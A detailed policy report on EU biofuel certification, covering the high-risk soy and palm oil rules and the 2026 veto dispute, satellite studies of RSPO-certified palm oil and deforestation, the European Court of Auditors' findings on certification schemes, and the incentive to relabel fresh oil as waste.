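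The 10% threshold is based on the share of a crop's expansion onto carbon-rich land that would roughly cancel the emissions a biofuel is supposed to save. Converting a hectare of such land adds 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and an average hectare yields 53.6 GJ of fuel, so the added emissions are 466 g/MJ. If 11% of the expansion is on such land, the average addition is about 51 g/MJ, roughly equal to the expected saving. In 2019 the same calculation gave 14%, which the Commission reduced by 30% as a precaution to reach 10%. In 2026 the Commission found that the new result of 11% confirmed the old threshold, but the same precaution would have lowered it to about 8%. *Open letter on high ILUC risk DA*, from the European environmental group Transport & Environment (T&E), had called for that reduction.

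The formula counts all expansion of a crop, including soy grown to feed pigs in China, so it does not isolate the effect of biofuel, which the models try to estimate. It can also miss soy that takes over pasture and pushes cattle into the forest. But it has the advantage of relying on events that people can observe and dispute, rather than on a model of a hypothetical world.

High-risk fuel may count towards renewable energy targets only up to each member state's 2019 level, and under the 2018 directive that limit must fall to zero by 2030. So far palm oil is the only crop listed as high-risk. Biofuels International's *EU palm oil imports declined further* (2026) reports that imports fell by about 5% in the 2025/26 marketing year, to 2.85 million tonnes, and that the German oilseed growers' association UFOP attributes the drop to the changes in the law. It is harder to say whether less forest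 was cleared as a result, since the oil can go to buyers elsewhere.

### Certifying low-risk batches

The law's one exception to the phase-out also relies on certificates. A grower of a high-risk crop can have part of the harvest certified as low-risk if it is additional, meaning it would not have existed without the incentive. It must come from higher yields on existing farmland or from previously unused land. Making fuel from this part of the harvest takes no crops from the food market, so in principle no one has to grow replacements.

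Suppose a farmer with 100 hectares could have expected 3.1 tonnes per hectare, given past harvests and the general trend in yields. The farmer invests in better seed and harvests 3.5 tonnes per hectare. Only the extra 40 of the 350 tonnes can be certified as low-risk.

The auditor must then check why the farmer made the investment. Farmers generally have to show that the reward for low-risk fuel made the investment financially attractive or removed some other barrier to it. The European Commission waives this test for smallholders and for abandoned or severely degraded land, because it assumes that the harvest is additional in those cases. The investment must also normally be no more than ten years old.

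This is an attempt to turn a market-wide effect into something an inspector can check on one farm. The inspector can verify the harvest easily enough, but has to judge what the farmer would have done without the incentive. A farmer who planned to buy better seed anyway has good reason to present the purchase as a response to the rules. A larger harvest may also be credited to an investment when good weather caused it. Requiring strict proof keeps out such cases but takes honest growers time and money. UCAB (2026), a Ukrainian farm business association, calls the required documentation an unrealistic burden.

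### The 2026 dispute over soy

Soy scored 8% in the 2019 assessment, just under the threshold. Indonesia and Malaysia, the largest palm oil producers, brought cases against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In January 2025 a WTO panel ruled largely in the EU's favour, but found that the EU had been slow to update its data and that its low-risk certification procedure had flaws.

The European Commission responded with new data and, on 10 April, adopted the *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/807* (2026). The regulation added soy to the high-risk list and set yearly steps for the phase-out, from 57.1% in 2026 to zero in 2030. It was a delegated act, which the Commission writes and the European Parliament can veto but not amend.

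The European Parliament vetoed the delegated act on 8 July by 388 votes to 248, with 24 abstentions, according to its *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use* (2026). Its first complaint, in *Objection to a delegated act* (2026), was that the Commission had measured expansion since 2014, while the existing rules require measuring it from 2008. Parliament thought soy would most likely stay below 10% if expansion were measured from 2008.

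The Commission's justification for the change was weak. It wanted a period long enough to smooth out yearly fluctuations, but that is at least as good a reason to start in 2008. Still, Parliament seems too confident about the result. The midpoint between the old 8% and the new 14.1% is about 11%, so a figure for the whole period could fall on either side of the threshold.

Parliament also objected that the data did not account for double-cropping, in which farmers harvest two crops a year from one field and the land is counted twice. The European Commission had replaced harvested area with planted area for Brazilian soy and maize. Any remaining double-counting would overstate soy's total expansion and, by itself, lower the share on former forest, because total expansion is the denominator. The objection is stronger against the growth condition, which soy meets by only 0.3 percentage points.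 ABIOVE, the Brazilian soy industry's association, disputes other parts of the calculation, including soy's productivity factor, which would have to rise from 1.0 to above 1.4 to take soy off the list.

The most politically important argument was about soy grown in Europe. Austria, supported by Hungary, Poland and Romania, argued in the Council of the EU's *Classification of soya under the ILUC methodology* (2026) that no one had shown a causal link between European soy and land clearing, and asked for European soy to be classed as low-risk. But an indirect effect does not depend on where the fuel crop grows. The EU produces only about 6% of the soy it consumes, so if a European mill sells its soy oil for fuel, food manufacturers will probably replace it with imports, as in the example of the certified rapeseed farm.

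Growers had a better argument. Oil makes up only about a fifth of the soybean, and most of the demand is for the protein meal, so burning more soy oil may cause little extra soy planting. However, food manufacturers who lose soy oil may buy palm oil instead, which is worse. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the industry's warning that European soy processing would become unprofitable without the fuel market. The European Parliament cited possible losses of €36 million for farmers, €120 million for processors and up to €1.3 billion for biodiesel producers. If fuel sales matter that much, they presumably affect how much soy farmers plant.

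T&E's *Why soy biofuels must be considered a high deforestation risk* (2026) had urged Parliament to let the act pass, citing land clearing in the Amazon and the Cerrado, Brazil's savannah. It noted that France, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands were already phasing out soy fuel. Biofuels International's *EU Parliament biofuels blunder could expose EU to billions a year* (2026) reported that after the vote T&E blamed lobbying by the bioenergy and farming industries.

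Parliament did not object to the phase-out of palm oil or to better rules for low-risk certification, but it blocked both because it could only accept or reject the whole act. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, had warned members that a veto could expose the EU to trade retaliation from Indonesia and Malaysia. Indonesia had already asked in March for permission to retaliate, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

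On 24 July the EU told the WTO that the changes would not take effect in September as planned and that it was considering what to do next, according to the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). Euractiv's *Brazil presses EU to revise soy biofuel rules after Parliament veto* (2026) reported that in August Brazil was pressing for softer rules on soy. The 2019 list therefore still applies, and soy biodiesel counts towards EU targets within the cap on food crops. Throughout the dispute, the two sides fought over a baseline year, world crop statistics and a threshold for an entire crop, none of which a farm's certificate could have settled.

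## Certified palm oil and forest loss measured by satellite

Researchers have tested certification against actual results more directly for palm oil than for any other biofuel feedstock. Satellites have recorded tree loss in Indonesia, the largest producer, every year since 2001, and the boundaries of most certified plantations there are public. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) used both sets of data to estimate how much forest certified plantations would have lost without certification. It found that certification had cut forest loss by a third, but mostly on land where little forest remained.

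### The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil

Companies and civil society groups founded the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) in 2004. It works much like the EU's voluntary schemes. An auditor inspects a palm oil mill and the plantations that supply it. About a fifth of the world's palm oil carries an RSPO certificate.

The RSPO applies the same plantation rules whether the oil ends up in food, soap or fuel. Makers of food and household goods are the main buyers of RSPO-certified oil, while palm oil for European biodiesel usually carries a certificate from another scheme, such as ISCC. Studies of the RSPO therefore test how well crop certification can protect forests, but do not test the EU's biofuel rules. Foreign demand for certificates also affects only part of the trade. According to Eco-Business' *Domestic demand eclipses exports in Indonesia's palm oil deforestation*, Indonesia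 used more than half of its own palm oil in 2024, a record driven partly by biodiesel.

Under the rules that applied during most of the research, growers could not clear primary forest or land of high conservation value, such as the habitat of rare species, after November 2005. They had to leave vegetation standing along rivers, obtain the consent of local communities and avoid planting more than 100 hectares on peat. They could use fire to clear land only in exceptional cases, such as a severe outbreak of pests. But they could clear forest that loggers had already thinned and plant smaller areas of peat. Carlson and colleagues attribute these gaps to a compromise between companies and campaigners in 2013. In late 2018 the RSPO tightened the standard by requiring growers to identify and conserve forest with a high carbon stock.

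### Comparing certified and uncertified plantations

Carlson and colleagues mapped 2,331 Indonesian plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. Of these, 163 supplied mills that had formally begun certification. RSPO members held another 228 that they had not yet certified, and the remaining 1,940 belonged to non-members. They counted land as forest if tree canopy covered more than 90% of it in 2000, excluding existing tree plantations. Carlson and colleagues used satellite images to track the loss of this forest, and the number of fires, up to 2015.

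The researchers matched certified plantations with uncertified ones on the same island that had been about as likely to seek a certificate. They calculated that likelihood from each plantation's characteristics before certification, such as past clearing and fires. Comparing the two groups without matching would have been misleading, because a company with no forest to clear can easily meet a rule against clearing it.

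The researchers next compared how the two groups changed over time. Their statistical model gave each plantation its own baseline to remove the influence of fixed differences such as ownership. It also adjusted for shocks that hit every plantation in the same year, such as a drought. If the gap between the groups widened after certification, the researchers attributed the change to the certificate. This assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without certification. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before certification, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

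In the results below, the P-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if certification had no effect.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of certification | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of dense forest | 33% lower (6.6% a year instead of 9.8%) | 0.028 |
| Loss of primary forest | 36% lower | 0.053 |
| Loss of forest on peat | No detectable effect | 0.50 |
| Fires | Lower, but the trends already differed before certification | 0.081 |

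The reduction in forest loss came mainly from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where it was 40%. In Sumatra, where certified plantations had less forest left, the effect was not statistically significant. The reduction was also no longer significant when the researchers counted areas with a thinner canopy as forest, perhaps because auditors were less likely to treat such land as protected. The peat result is weak evidence either way because few certified plantations had forest on peat.

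Carlson and colleagues estimated that certification had reduced forest loss by a third, which saved only about 21 square kilometres by 2015. Over the same period, the certified plantations lost 91 square kilometres of forest, including 23 of primary forest. The researchers could not tell how much of this clearing, if any, broke the RSPO's rules, because growers did not have to publish the boundaries of the areas they had promised to protect.

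### Little forest left to lose

In 2000, forest covered 12% of the land in plantations that later gained certification, compared with 36% in the others. Growers had started planting the certified plantations in 1993, on average, long before the RSPO existed. By 2015, certified plantations contained 330 of the 38,286 square kilometres of forest remaining in Indonesian oil palm plantations, so even if certification had stopped all clearing from then on, it would have protected less than 1% of that forest.

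This pattern has ordinary causes. A plantation needs a working mill before it can be certified, and by the time there is enough fruit to supply one, much of the land has been cleared. Companies also tend to certify their oldest plantations first. But incentives make the pattern worse. A company with a lot of forest pays more for audits and for managing protected areas. Indonesian law also requires companies to use all the arable land they lease, including forested land, so a company that wants a certificate has good reason to lease land with few trees.

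More troublingly, companies may have cleared forest early so that they could qualify later. Certified plantations lost 84% of their forest between 2000 and 2015, about 97% of it before they applied, while uncertified plantations lost 38%. The main analysis treated this as a difference between the groups and matched plantations by how much they had cleared up to 2008. In a second analysis, Carlson and colleagues matched them only up to 2003, before the RSPO existed. With this matching, plantations that were later certified cleared 36% more than comparable ones four to eight years before certification. They cleared 20% less afterwards, but this difference was not statistically significant.

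If companies cleared land early to get ahead of the rules, the 33% figure overstates the benefit, because certification would have brought some of the clearing forward. The timing may also have an innocent explanation, since companies often apply for certification when a new mill opens, and by then they have finished clearing land to supply it. Satellite images cannot show why companies cleared land when they did.

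### Fires, orangutans and village life

Other studies found weaker effects or none. Cattau, Marlier and DeFries (2016), in *Effectiveness of Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) for reducing fires*, compared 28 certified and 25 uncertified concessions (areas the government allocates to plantation companies). Certified concessions had fewer fires on non-peat soil in wet years, but there was no consistent difference in dry years, or on peat in any year. Certification thus seemed to help where fires were least likely and easiest to control. Only about 16% of the fires on the concessions studied were on non-peat soil in wet years.

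The finding for peat is weakly supported because only four of the certified concessions were on peat. The researchers also looked only at land that companies had cleared or planted by 2012, so they missed the fires that companies set to clear new land.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of palm oil certification in delivering multiple sustainability objectives* (2018), Morgans, Meijaard and colleagues compared 91 certified concessions in Kalimantan with similar uncertified ones on orangutan numbers, fires, poverty, health facilities, crop yields and share prices. They found no significant difference on any measure, although yields and share prices tended to be better with certification. The estimated number of orangutans fell from 18 to about 12 per certified concession and from about 23 to 18 per uncertified one.

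This study doesn't contradict the finding on forest loss because it didn't measure forest loss. Some of its indicators were crude. Families' applications for poverty certificates, for instance, can rise because more families learn about the benefits. The share-price comparison covered only 14 companies. A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in data like these.

Morgans and colleagues criticize the standard itself more strongly, because a rule to "maintain" a threatened species requires nothing of a plantation where the species has already disappeared. They recommend setting measurable targets relative to each plantation's starting point, so that owners don't receive credit for avoiding destruction on land that was already bare.

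### Clearing that moves next door

A certificate can also change what happens on uncertified land nearby. In *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020) studied forest within 82 kilometres of palm oil mills in Kalimantan, which they estimated to be the distance over which mills buy fruit. They compared places by how much of the local milling capacity was certified, and also looked at uncertified plantations owned by companies that had certified other plantations.

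Indonesian zoning turned out to matter a great deal. Oil palm is largely illegal in the forest estate, the land that the government has set aside as forest. It is legal on land zoned for farming and other uses, much of which is also covered in trees. Between 2009 and 2016, certification had these estimated effects:

| Where | Forest saved (+) or lost (−) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| On certified land | +28 km² | +19 to +37 |
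| On uncertified land in the forest estate | +49 km² | +7 to +141 |
| On uncertified land zoned for farming and other uses | −46 km² | −72 to −18 |

Heilmayr and colleagues suspect that certified mills asked their suppliers to prove their fruit was legal, and that small farmers who might have planted in the forest estate then cleared legally available forest instead. If so, the certificate helped enforce Indonesian law but did little to protect forests overall.

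The combined effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and about a fifth of the researchers' simulations showed a net loss of forest. Even their highest estimate of the forest saved was less than 2% of the 14,432 square kilometres that Kalimantan's oil palm concessions had lost since 2009. The analysis also leaves out indirect land-use change in other countries.

### Pledges kept without an extra effect

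Many palm oil companies have gone further than the RSPO's older rules by pledging not to produce or buy palm oil from newly cleared land. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) examines both compliance with these pledges and their additionality. Compliance means that plantations in the companies' supply chains had stopped clearing forest, and additionality means that they cleared less than they would have without a pledge.

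The researchers compared 328 concessions linked to mill owners with a pledge and 164 linked to mill owners without one:

| | Forest loss per year, 2001–2012 | Forest loss per year, 2018–2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.6 |
| Owner without a pledge | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.5 |

Companies with pledges mostly kept them, but forest loss fell almost as much where there was no pledge. The difference, about 0.1 percentage points, was not statistically significant. An auditor who visited only the companies with pledges would have accurately reported a success, but would have missed the similar decline elsewhere.

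Stigler and colleagues offer several explanations for the general decline. By 2012, forest covered only about a tenth of the concessions in either group. Low palm oil prices from 2018 to 2020 made new plantations less profitable, and the government had restricted new permits and the clearing of peat. The pledges might matter more if prices rose and governments relaxed their rules.

The comparison could also understate what the pledges achieved, because growers in the control group, who had no pledge, may have stopped clearing forest to avoid losing future customers. The researchers again found no significant benefit when they grouped concessions by buyer instead of mill owner, but those results are less reliable. A mill had only about an even chance of selling to the same refining company from one year to the next, so it is hard to say which growers were subject to a pledge.

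### Evidence from other places and crops

A 2026 systematic review covered 53 studies of the RSPO. Rural 21's *RSPO alone cannot make palm oil deforestation free* reports that certification often raises yields and revenue, although its costs sometimes cancel out the extra profit. Near certified plantations, communities that already sell much of what they produce sometimes have better health care and less poverty, but communities that live mainly from subsistence farming do not show the same pattern. The review's findings on forests support those from Borneo. Certification reduces clearing on certified land, but clearing sometimes increases nearby, and Rural 21 reports no statistically significant effect on deforestation overall.

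Three-quarters of the studies concern Southeast Asia, so the conclusions may not apply elsewhere. Researchers led by the University of Michigan found no evidence that certification effectively protected forests in Guatemala, according to McGill University's *Palm oil plantations and deforestation in Guatemala*.

The record for other products is similarly uneven. Carlson and colleagues cite studies of certified coffee, logging and timber plantations that found reductions in deforestation of 2% to 25%, and others that found none. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) estimated that certification of logging companies in Kalimantan reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification had no significant effect on fires, and more small gaps appeared in the forest.

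The best-known success for soy is Brazil's Soy Moratorium, an agreement among traders rather than a certificate. The traders agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Stigler and colleagues report that the moratorium contributed to lower deforestation, though some clearing may have moved to areas it did not cover.

### How defenders and critics read the evidence

In the RSPO's favor, certification reduced clearing where dense forest remained, and the reduction was at least as large as those found for comparable schemes. The benefit should also grow over time if certified growers keep protecting the remaining forest while others keep clearing theirs. The 2018 rules are another reason not to judge today's standard by data that end in 2015, but their effect is difficult to test because deforestation was already low on nearly all Indonesian plantations when they began.

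The defence of certification is weaker on fires. A reply to Morgans's study, quoted in ABC's *'Sustainable palm oil' may not be so sustainable after all*, cites 66% and 75% fewer fire hotspots on certified plantations. Carlson and colleagues also found fewer fires there, but the difference appeared several years before certification, so certification probably didn't cause it.

Critics object mainly to what the certificate allows. In Mongabay's *RSPO fails to deliver on environmental and social sustainability study finds* (2018), the Changing Markets Foundation, a campaign group, complained that growers could still clear secondary forest and drain peat, and did not have to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The 2018 revision answered part of this complaint. Others doubt that the RSPO enforces its rules. In November 2026 Rainforest Action Network, in *RSPO Failure Allows Deforestation-linked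 Fangiono Palm Oil to Flow*, accused the RSPO of letting palm oil linked to deforestation by the Fangiono group into supposedly sustainable supply chains. This is a campaign group's allegation about one company, so it is weak evidence of the average effect of certification.

Much of the disagreement is about what buyers should expect. A one-third cut in forest loss is a good result for a voluntary scheme, but shoppers would be wrong to take "sustainable" to mean that no forest was cleared. Carlson similarly says in Mongabay's *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017) that the standard at the time was not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation, but that they should not all abandon the RSPO.

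### What made the comparison possible

Satellite images let the researchers measure forest loss in the same way on certified and uncertified land, without asking the owners for permission or data. Few other effects of farming are so easy to see from space. Orangutans, for example, do not show up in satellite images, so Morgans and colleagues had to rely on population estimates based on nest counts and interviews.

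Even satellite measurements of tree cover can be misleading. *Sustainable palm oil certification inadvertently affects production efficiency in Malaysia* used satellite data to argue that certification made plantations less productive, because certified ones had a thinner canopy. *Sustainable Palm Oil Certification Has No Detectable Impacts on Plantation Production Efficiency* (2025) re-examined the question and found that routine replanting of old palms had temporarily removed the canopy on about a third of the certified area.

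The researchers also needed to know which land was certified. In 2016, Cattau and colleagues had no public map of certified plantations, so they studied only companies that had certified either at least 85% of their land or none of it. They could locate only 58 of the 167 concessions in the first group. The RSPO's members had voted in 2013 to give it their maps, but Indonesia and Malaysia questioned whether this was legal. Carlson and colleagues later obtained some boundaries from the RSPO and traced others from published audit reports, which together covered 81% of Indonesia's certified plantations.

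Finally, researchers could compare the certified plantations with hundreds of uncertified ones. Requiring every producer to be certified widens coverage but removes this comparison group. Frontier AI developers are so few that matching certified firms with similar uncertified ones would be nearly impossible even under a voluntary scheme.

Measuring the effect of certification requires records from before certification as well as a comparison group. Indonesia's first RSPO certificate dates from 2009, and the satellite fire data go back to 2002. Without the earlier data, Carlson and colleagues could have mistaken a long-standing difference in fires between certified and uncertified plantations for an effect of certification.

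## What the European Court of Auditors found in 2016

In 2016 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and policies, examined whether the Commission and the member states had set up a reliable certification system for biofuel. It concluded that the system was "not fully reliable". The audit looked at the certifiers, whereas the satellite studies of palm oil tested whether certified plantations lost less forest.

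### What the Court could examine

The audit ran from May to November 2015 and covered the Commission's decisions to recognise schemes since 2011. The Court of Auditors examined closely how the Commission had assessed four schemes, and searched public sources to find out who ran each of the 19 schemes then recognised. Its staff also visited Germany, France, Poland and the United Kingdom, which produced or used the most biofuel, to see how officials compiled their figures.

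Schemes and certification bodies receive no EU money, so the Court had no right to audit them. They agreed to information visits, but the Court's staff could not test whether their certificates were correct. The report therefore does not estimate how much certified fuel broke the rules. It identifies places where a false certificate could have gone unnoticed, which is weaker evidence than a count of false certificates. It also does not name the schemes, so a fuel buyer could not use it to avoid the worst ones.

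### Recognition on paper

To decide on an application, the Commission had a contractor compare the scheme's written standards and procedures with the directive. The Court of Auditors found that the contractor had applied this method correctly in the four cases the Court examined. But reading a scheme's documents could not reveal how the scheme worked in practice. One scheme required its auditors to visit farms in certain circumstances, but they had not visited any. Another had detailed rules on wetland and peatland in France, which its auditors could hardly apply because no accurate map of either existed.

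The auditors also found in the documents that three of the four schemes did not effectively check whether farmers followed the EU's environmental rules. Some relied on government inspections but had no access to the results.

The Commission also took until December 2014 to define "highly biodiverse grassland", which member states should have been protecting since 2010. Some schemes banned all conversion of grassland in the meantime. Three others left out the grassland criterion and received only partial recognition, yet the Court of Auditors found that their fuel counted as meeting every criterion.

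### No supervision afterwards

The Commission did not supervise schemes after recognising them. It could withdraw recognition after a serious breach, but had no routine way of learning about one. The Court of Auditors found no dedicated channel for complaints about schemes. The EU's general complaints website accepted only complaints about national authorities, and the Commission did not check how schemes handled the complaints they received.

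A business that failed an audit could try another certification body. The new auditors were supposed to ask for the earlier report, but if they worked for a different scheme and the business refused to hand it over, they could not see it.

Some governments added their own controls. German officials could attend any audit by a certification body based in Germany, and the body had to pay their travel costs if the audit was abroad. Poland required schemes and certification bodies to open an office there. The Court of Auditors objected that such national conditions undermined a common EU system. The objection is persuasive for the Polish rule, since an office in Poland is weak evidence of the quality of an audit. But the German rule was the only arrangement in the report that let a public official watch an auditor at work.

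### Who ran the schemes

Of the 19 schemes, five belonged to their members, seven to consortia or associations, two to public bodies, four to private companies and one, a tool for calculating emissions, to a research institute. The member-owned schemes had elected boards and published statutes. The Court of Auditors found no information on the governance of two of the company-owned schemes, and one of the 19 did not seem to have a web page.

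The Court was concerned that a few fuel businesses could control the rules for certifying their own fuel. It did not show that any had abused this position, but outsiders had little chance of finding out if they had. In March 2015 the Commission asked the schemes to publish more about themselves. The request was not binding and set no deadline, and almost a year later many schemes had not complied.

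### Waste and the official statistics

Fuel from waste counted twice towards the 10% transport target, so biodiesel from used cooking oil often sold for more than biodiesel from fresh oil. This gave traders a reason to pass off fresh oil as used. The Commission had recognised certification schemes without assessing whether they traced used oil back to its source, such as a restaurant. In October 2014 it advised the schemes to audit these sources and warned of "a real risk of fraud". The Court of Auditors concluded that fuel had counted double for at least three years without adequate checks. It documented a risk of fraud but no proven case. The fraud suspected in 2023 involved the same incentive.

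Countries also disagreed about what counted as waste. Sweden gave double credit for fuel made from tall oil, a by-product of wood processing. The United Kingdom did not, because the chemical industry had a use for the oil.

A more basic problem was that the national statistics did not reliably show how much biofuel met the EU's criteria. Until January 2015 Polish law did not require biofuel to meet these criteria, but Poland reported all its biofuel as compliant. In 2014 this came to 705,000 tonnes of oil equivalent, about 5% of the EU's compliant total. France reported no compliant biofuel for 2011 because its system was not fully running. Eurostat published both countries' figures as it received them.

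Double-counted fuel made up another 22% of the compliant total in 2014. These shares measure how much fuel had weak evidence behind it. Much of that fuel may still have been sustainable, so the Court of Auditors said only that the statistics "might be overestimated".

### The Commission's replies

The Commission responded to each criticism in a reply printed with the report:

| Criticism | Commission's reply |
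|---|---|
| Recognition ignored social harm, such as forced labour, and displaced land clearing | Legislators had not made either a mandatory criterion, and the cap on food-crop fuel limited land clearing |
| Schemes did not properly check EU farm rules | National authorities already checked them under the common agricultural policy |
| Schemes did not verify the origin of waste | Assessments covered all feedstocks, and the higher fraud risk emerged only after countries introduced double counting |
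| A few businesses controlled some schemes | The directive had no rules on governance, but new assessments would examine ownership |
| The Commission did not supervise schemes | Legislators had limited its powers, and independent auditors checked the businesses |
| There was no complaints system | People could contact the Commission, which now required schemes to have a system of their own |
| A business could hide a failed audit | Since November 2015, auditors had to demand access to all relevant information, including from other schemes |
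| Statistics were unreliable | Member states were responsible for their data, and the Commission could not legally contest Poland's |

The Commission had a good legal defence on supervision, because the Court of Auditors itself acknowledged that the 2009 directive did not require the Commission to supervise schemes. But pointing to independent auditors did not answer the criticism, because the Court was asking who checked those auditors. The Commission's reply on waste was also weak. Double counting was part of the 2009 directive, so the Commission could have foreseen that waste would sell for a higher price and that some sellers might cheat.

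### Competition among recognised schemes

In 2011 the Commission recognised the first seven schemes, which included ISCC, RSB and schemes for sugar cane and soy. Günther Oettinger, then the energy commissioner, called them a good example of "a transparent and reliable system", according to the news site Renewable Carbon.

*Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) draws on the work of the political scientist Stefan Renckens to describe how the mix of schemes changed. Many of the first seven were older than the directive. By 2014 there were 19, and industry associations and individual businesses ran a larger share of them. The newer schemes could write their standards to match the EU's legal minimum.

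Suppose, using invented prices, that one scheme charges an oil mill €4,000 a year and checks only what the law requires. Another charges €7,000 because it also checks working conditions and consults environmental groups and local communities before changing its rules. Both certificates make the mill's oil eligible for the same quotas in every member state, so the mill saves €3,000 a year by choosing the cheaper scheme, unless a customer pays extra for the stricter one. Renckens complains that schemes that spend money to involve many groups have to compete with schemes that mainly represent one industry.

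Competition has advantages. It keeps down the cost of certification, which matters most to small producers, and a specialised scheme can adapt its rules to local conditions. Faveri and Auld note that private schemes also helped the EU treat imported fuel fairly, since foreign and European producers could use the same ones. The Commission said that schemes can respond quickly to new problems and that many had tightened their checks on waste on their own initiative.

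Competition also could not push the sustainability criteria below the legal minimum. Audit rigour was less protected, because the Commission's early guidance set only general requirements for auditors' independence and skills. A scheme could save money by accepting shorter visits or less experienced auditors without fuel buyers noticing. Renckens's account makes this danger plausible, but it describes who entered the market and does not measure whether audits got worse. According to Faveri and Auld, the number of recognised schemes had fallen to 15 by late 2023, with nine more seeking approval.

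### New rules from 2015 to 2025

The first reforms came before the Court published its report. In September 2015 legislators amended the directive to make schemes publish a list of their certification bodies and say who oversaw each one. Faveri and Auld add that schemes also had to report to the Commission every year on their audits, how they handled breaches and how they involved outside groups. The amendment also listed the feedstocks that could count double.

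More detailed rules took much longer. One chapter of Implementing Regulation 2022/996, the main text on audits, sets requirements for schemes' governance, internal monitoring, complaints procedures and transparency. The regulation entered into force in June 2022, but the European Commission gave schemes until 30 December 2023 to apply it, more than seven years after the Court's report. Under a 2022 protocol for assessing schemes, they are also expected to train certification bodies and track their auditors' training, according to Faveri and Auld.

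Accreditation of certification bodies has been the hardest part to put into practice. The European Commission postponed it for the second time in February 2025, partly because it was still unclear which standards to use. The amendment named those standards and required the Commission to check by the end of 2025 whether each recognised scheme's rules were suitable for accreditation, in consultation with the European association of accreditation bodies. That association still had evaluation reports on schemes to approve in February 2026, according to European Accreditation's *Technical Management Board meeting 16-17 February* (2026), so the work may have overrun.

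### What was still missing in 2023

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's support for sustainable biofuels in transport* (2023) left out certification because the 2016 report had covered it. The 2023 report therefore cannot show whether audits had improved, but it did revisit the data on which the targets depend.

The Commission still lacked full information on where feedstock came from. The EU's annual energy statistics counted fuel made in a member state from imported feedstock as that country's own production. Legislators had ordered an EU-wide database to trace biofuel from the first collection point to the final user, but in March 2023 the Commission was still registering businesses and schemes.

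The Court of Auditors also compared two sets of figures that governments submit under different laws. Seventeen countries reported no fuel from certain palm oil residues in one set, but nine of them reported some in the other. One country classed 13% of its biofuel as unsustainable in the first set and none in the second. The Commission did not compare the two sets, so such contradictions went unnoticed.

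Problems with waste feedstocks also remained. Countries still classified some feedstocks differently, including brown grease and starch slurry. Germany published its list of approved feedstocks, while Finland kept its list confidential. The price of used cooking oil had almost doubled in two years, to €1,400 a tonne in February 2022, and could exceed that of fresh oil. The share of used cooking oil in French biofuel that was collected in France fell from 56% in 2014 to 14% in 2022, so auditors increasingly had to go abroad to check the source. Legislators had limited how much this oil and certain animal fats could count towards the targets, partly because of the fraud risk, but the Court of Auditors found no explanation for setting the limit at 1.7% of transport energy.

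The totals could be misleading even when fuel was correctly certified, because some of it counted twice. The EU officially reached its 2020 target with a renewable share of 10.2% in transport, but the Court of Auditors put the share at 7.5% without double counting and a similar bonus for electricity.

### Which recommendations were carried out

The table compares the Court's 2016 recommendations with later rules and with its own findings in 2023.

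| Recommendation | What happened | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| Have schemes assess social harm and displaced land clearing | The mandatory criteria for certified fuel still omit social harm, and separate limits on crop fuels address land clearing | Mostly not |
| Verify compliance with EU farm rules | These rules are no longer among the main biofuel criteria | No, and largely obsolete |
| Require evidence of the origin of waste | Guidance in 2014 and more detailed audit rules from 2022 | In the rules, but the fraud risk remained |
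| Reduce conflicts of interest in schemes | Governance rules in 2022 | Yes, in the rules |
| Make schemes publish more information | New duties in 2015 and 2022 | Yes, in the rules |
| Supervise how schemes operate | Annual reports and national supervision, with accreditation due in 2027 | Partly |
| Require a complaints system | Rules on complaints in 2022 | Yes, in the rules |
| Back up national statistics with evidence | The Commission rejected extra declarations, and a database was still incomplete in 2023 | Mostly not |
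| Agree on what counts as waste | A common list in 2015, but countries still interpreted it differently in 2023 | Partly |

The Commission made the most progress on recommendations it could meet by writing a rule. Not all of these changes were purely responses to the Court, since legislators had already adopted some in 2015. Supervision is the most important unfinished item. A scheme's annual report is another document written by the scheme, and it may not reveal that an auditor skipped a farm visit. Accreditation could help if accreditors accompany auditors to farms and mills, but if they mostly review procedures, they could miss the same failures the Commission missed before 2016.

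## Waste-oil biodiesel from China and what the audits could not establish

In March 2023 the German government told the European Commission that some biodiesel from China might not be made from the wastes listed in its paperwork. The European Court of Auditors had described this kind of risk in 2016. The Commission had a specific accusation, a named scheme and the auditors' reports, but after more than two years it still could not say what the fuel had been made of.

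### What a waste label is worth

An annex to the renewable energy directive lists the wastes and residues whose fuel counts double towards the transport targets, including used cooking oil and oily waste water from palm oil mills. A tonne of biodiesel contains about 37 gigajoules (GJ), so a supplier that must show 74,000 GJ of renewable energy needs 2,000 tonnes of ordinary biodiesel, or 1,000 tonnes labelled as made from waste.

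Suppose suppliers will pay €300, an invented price, for the right to count a tonne of ordinary biodiesel. The waste label is then worth up to €300 more per tonne, so someone who relabels a cargo of 10,000 tonnes can gain up to €3 million without changing the fuel.

Labelling palm oil as waste oil brings even greater benefits, because the fuel also avoids the cap on food-crop fuel and the phase-out of high-risk crops, and its reported carbon figure improves.

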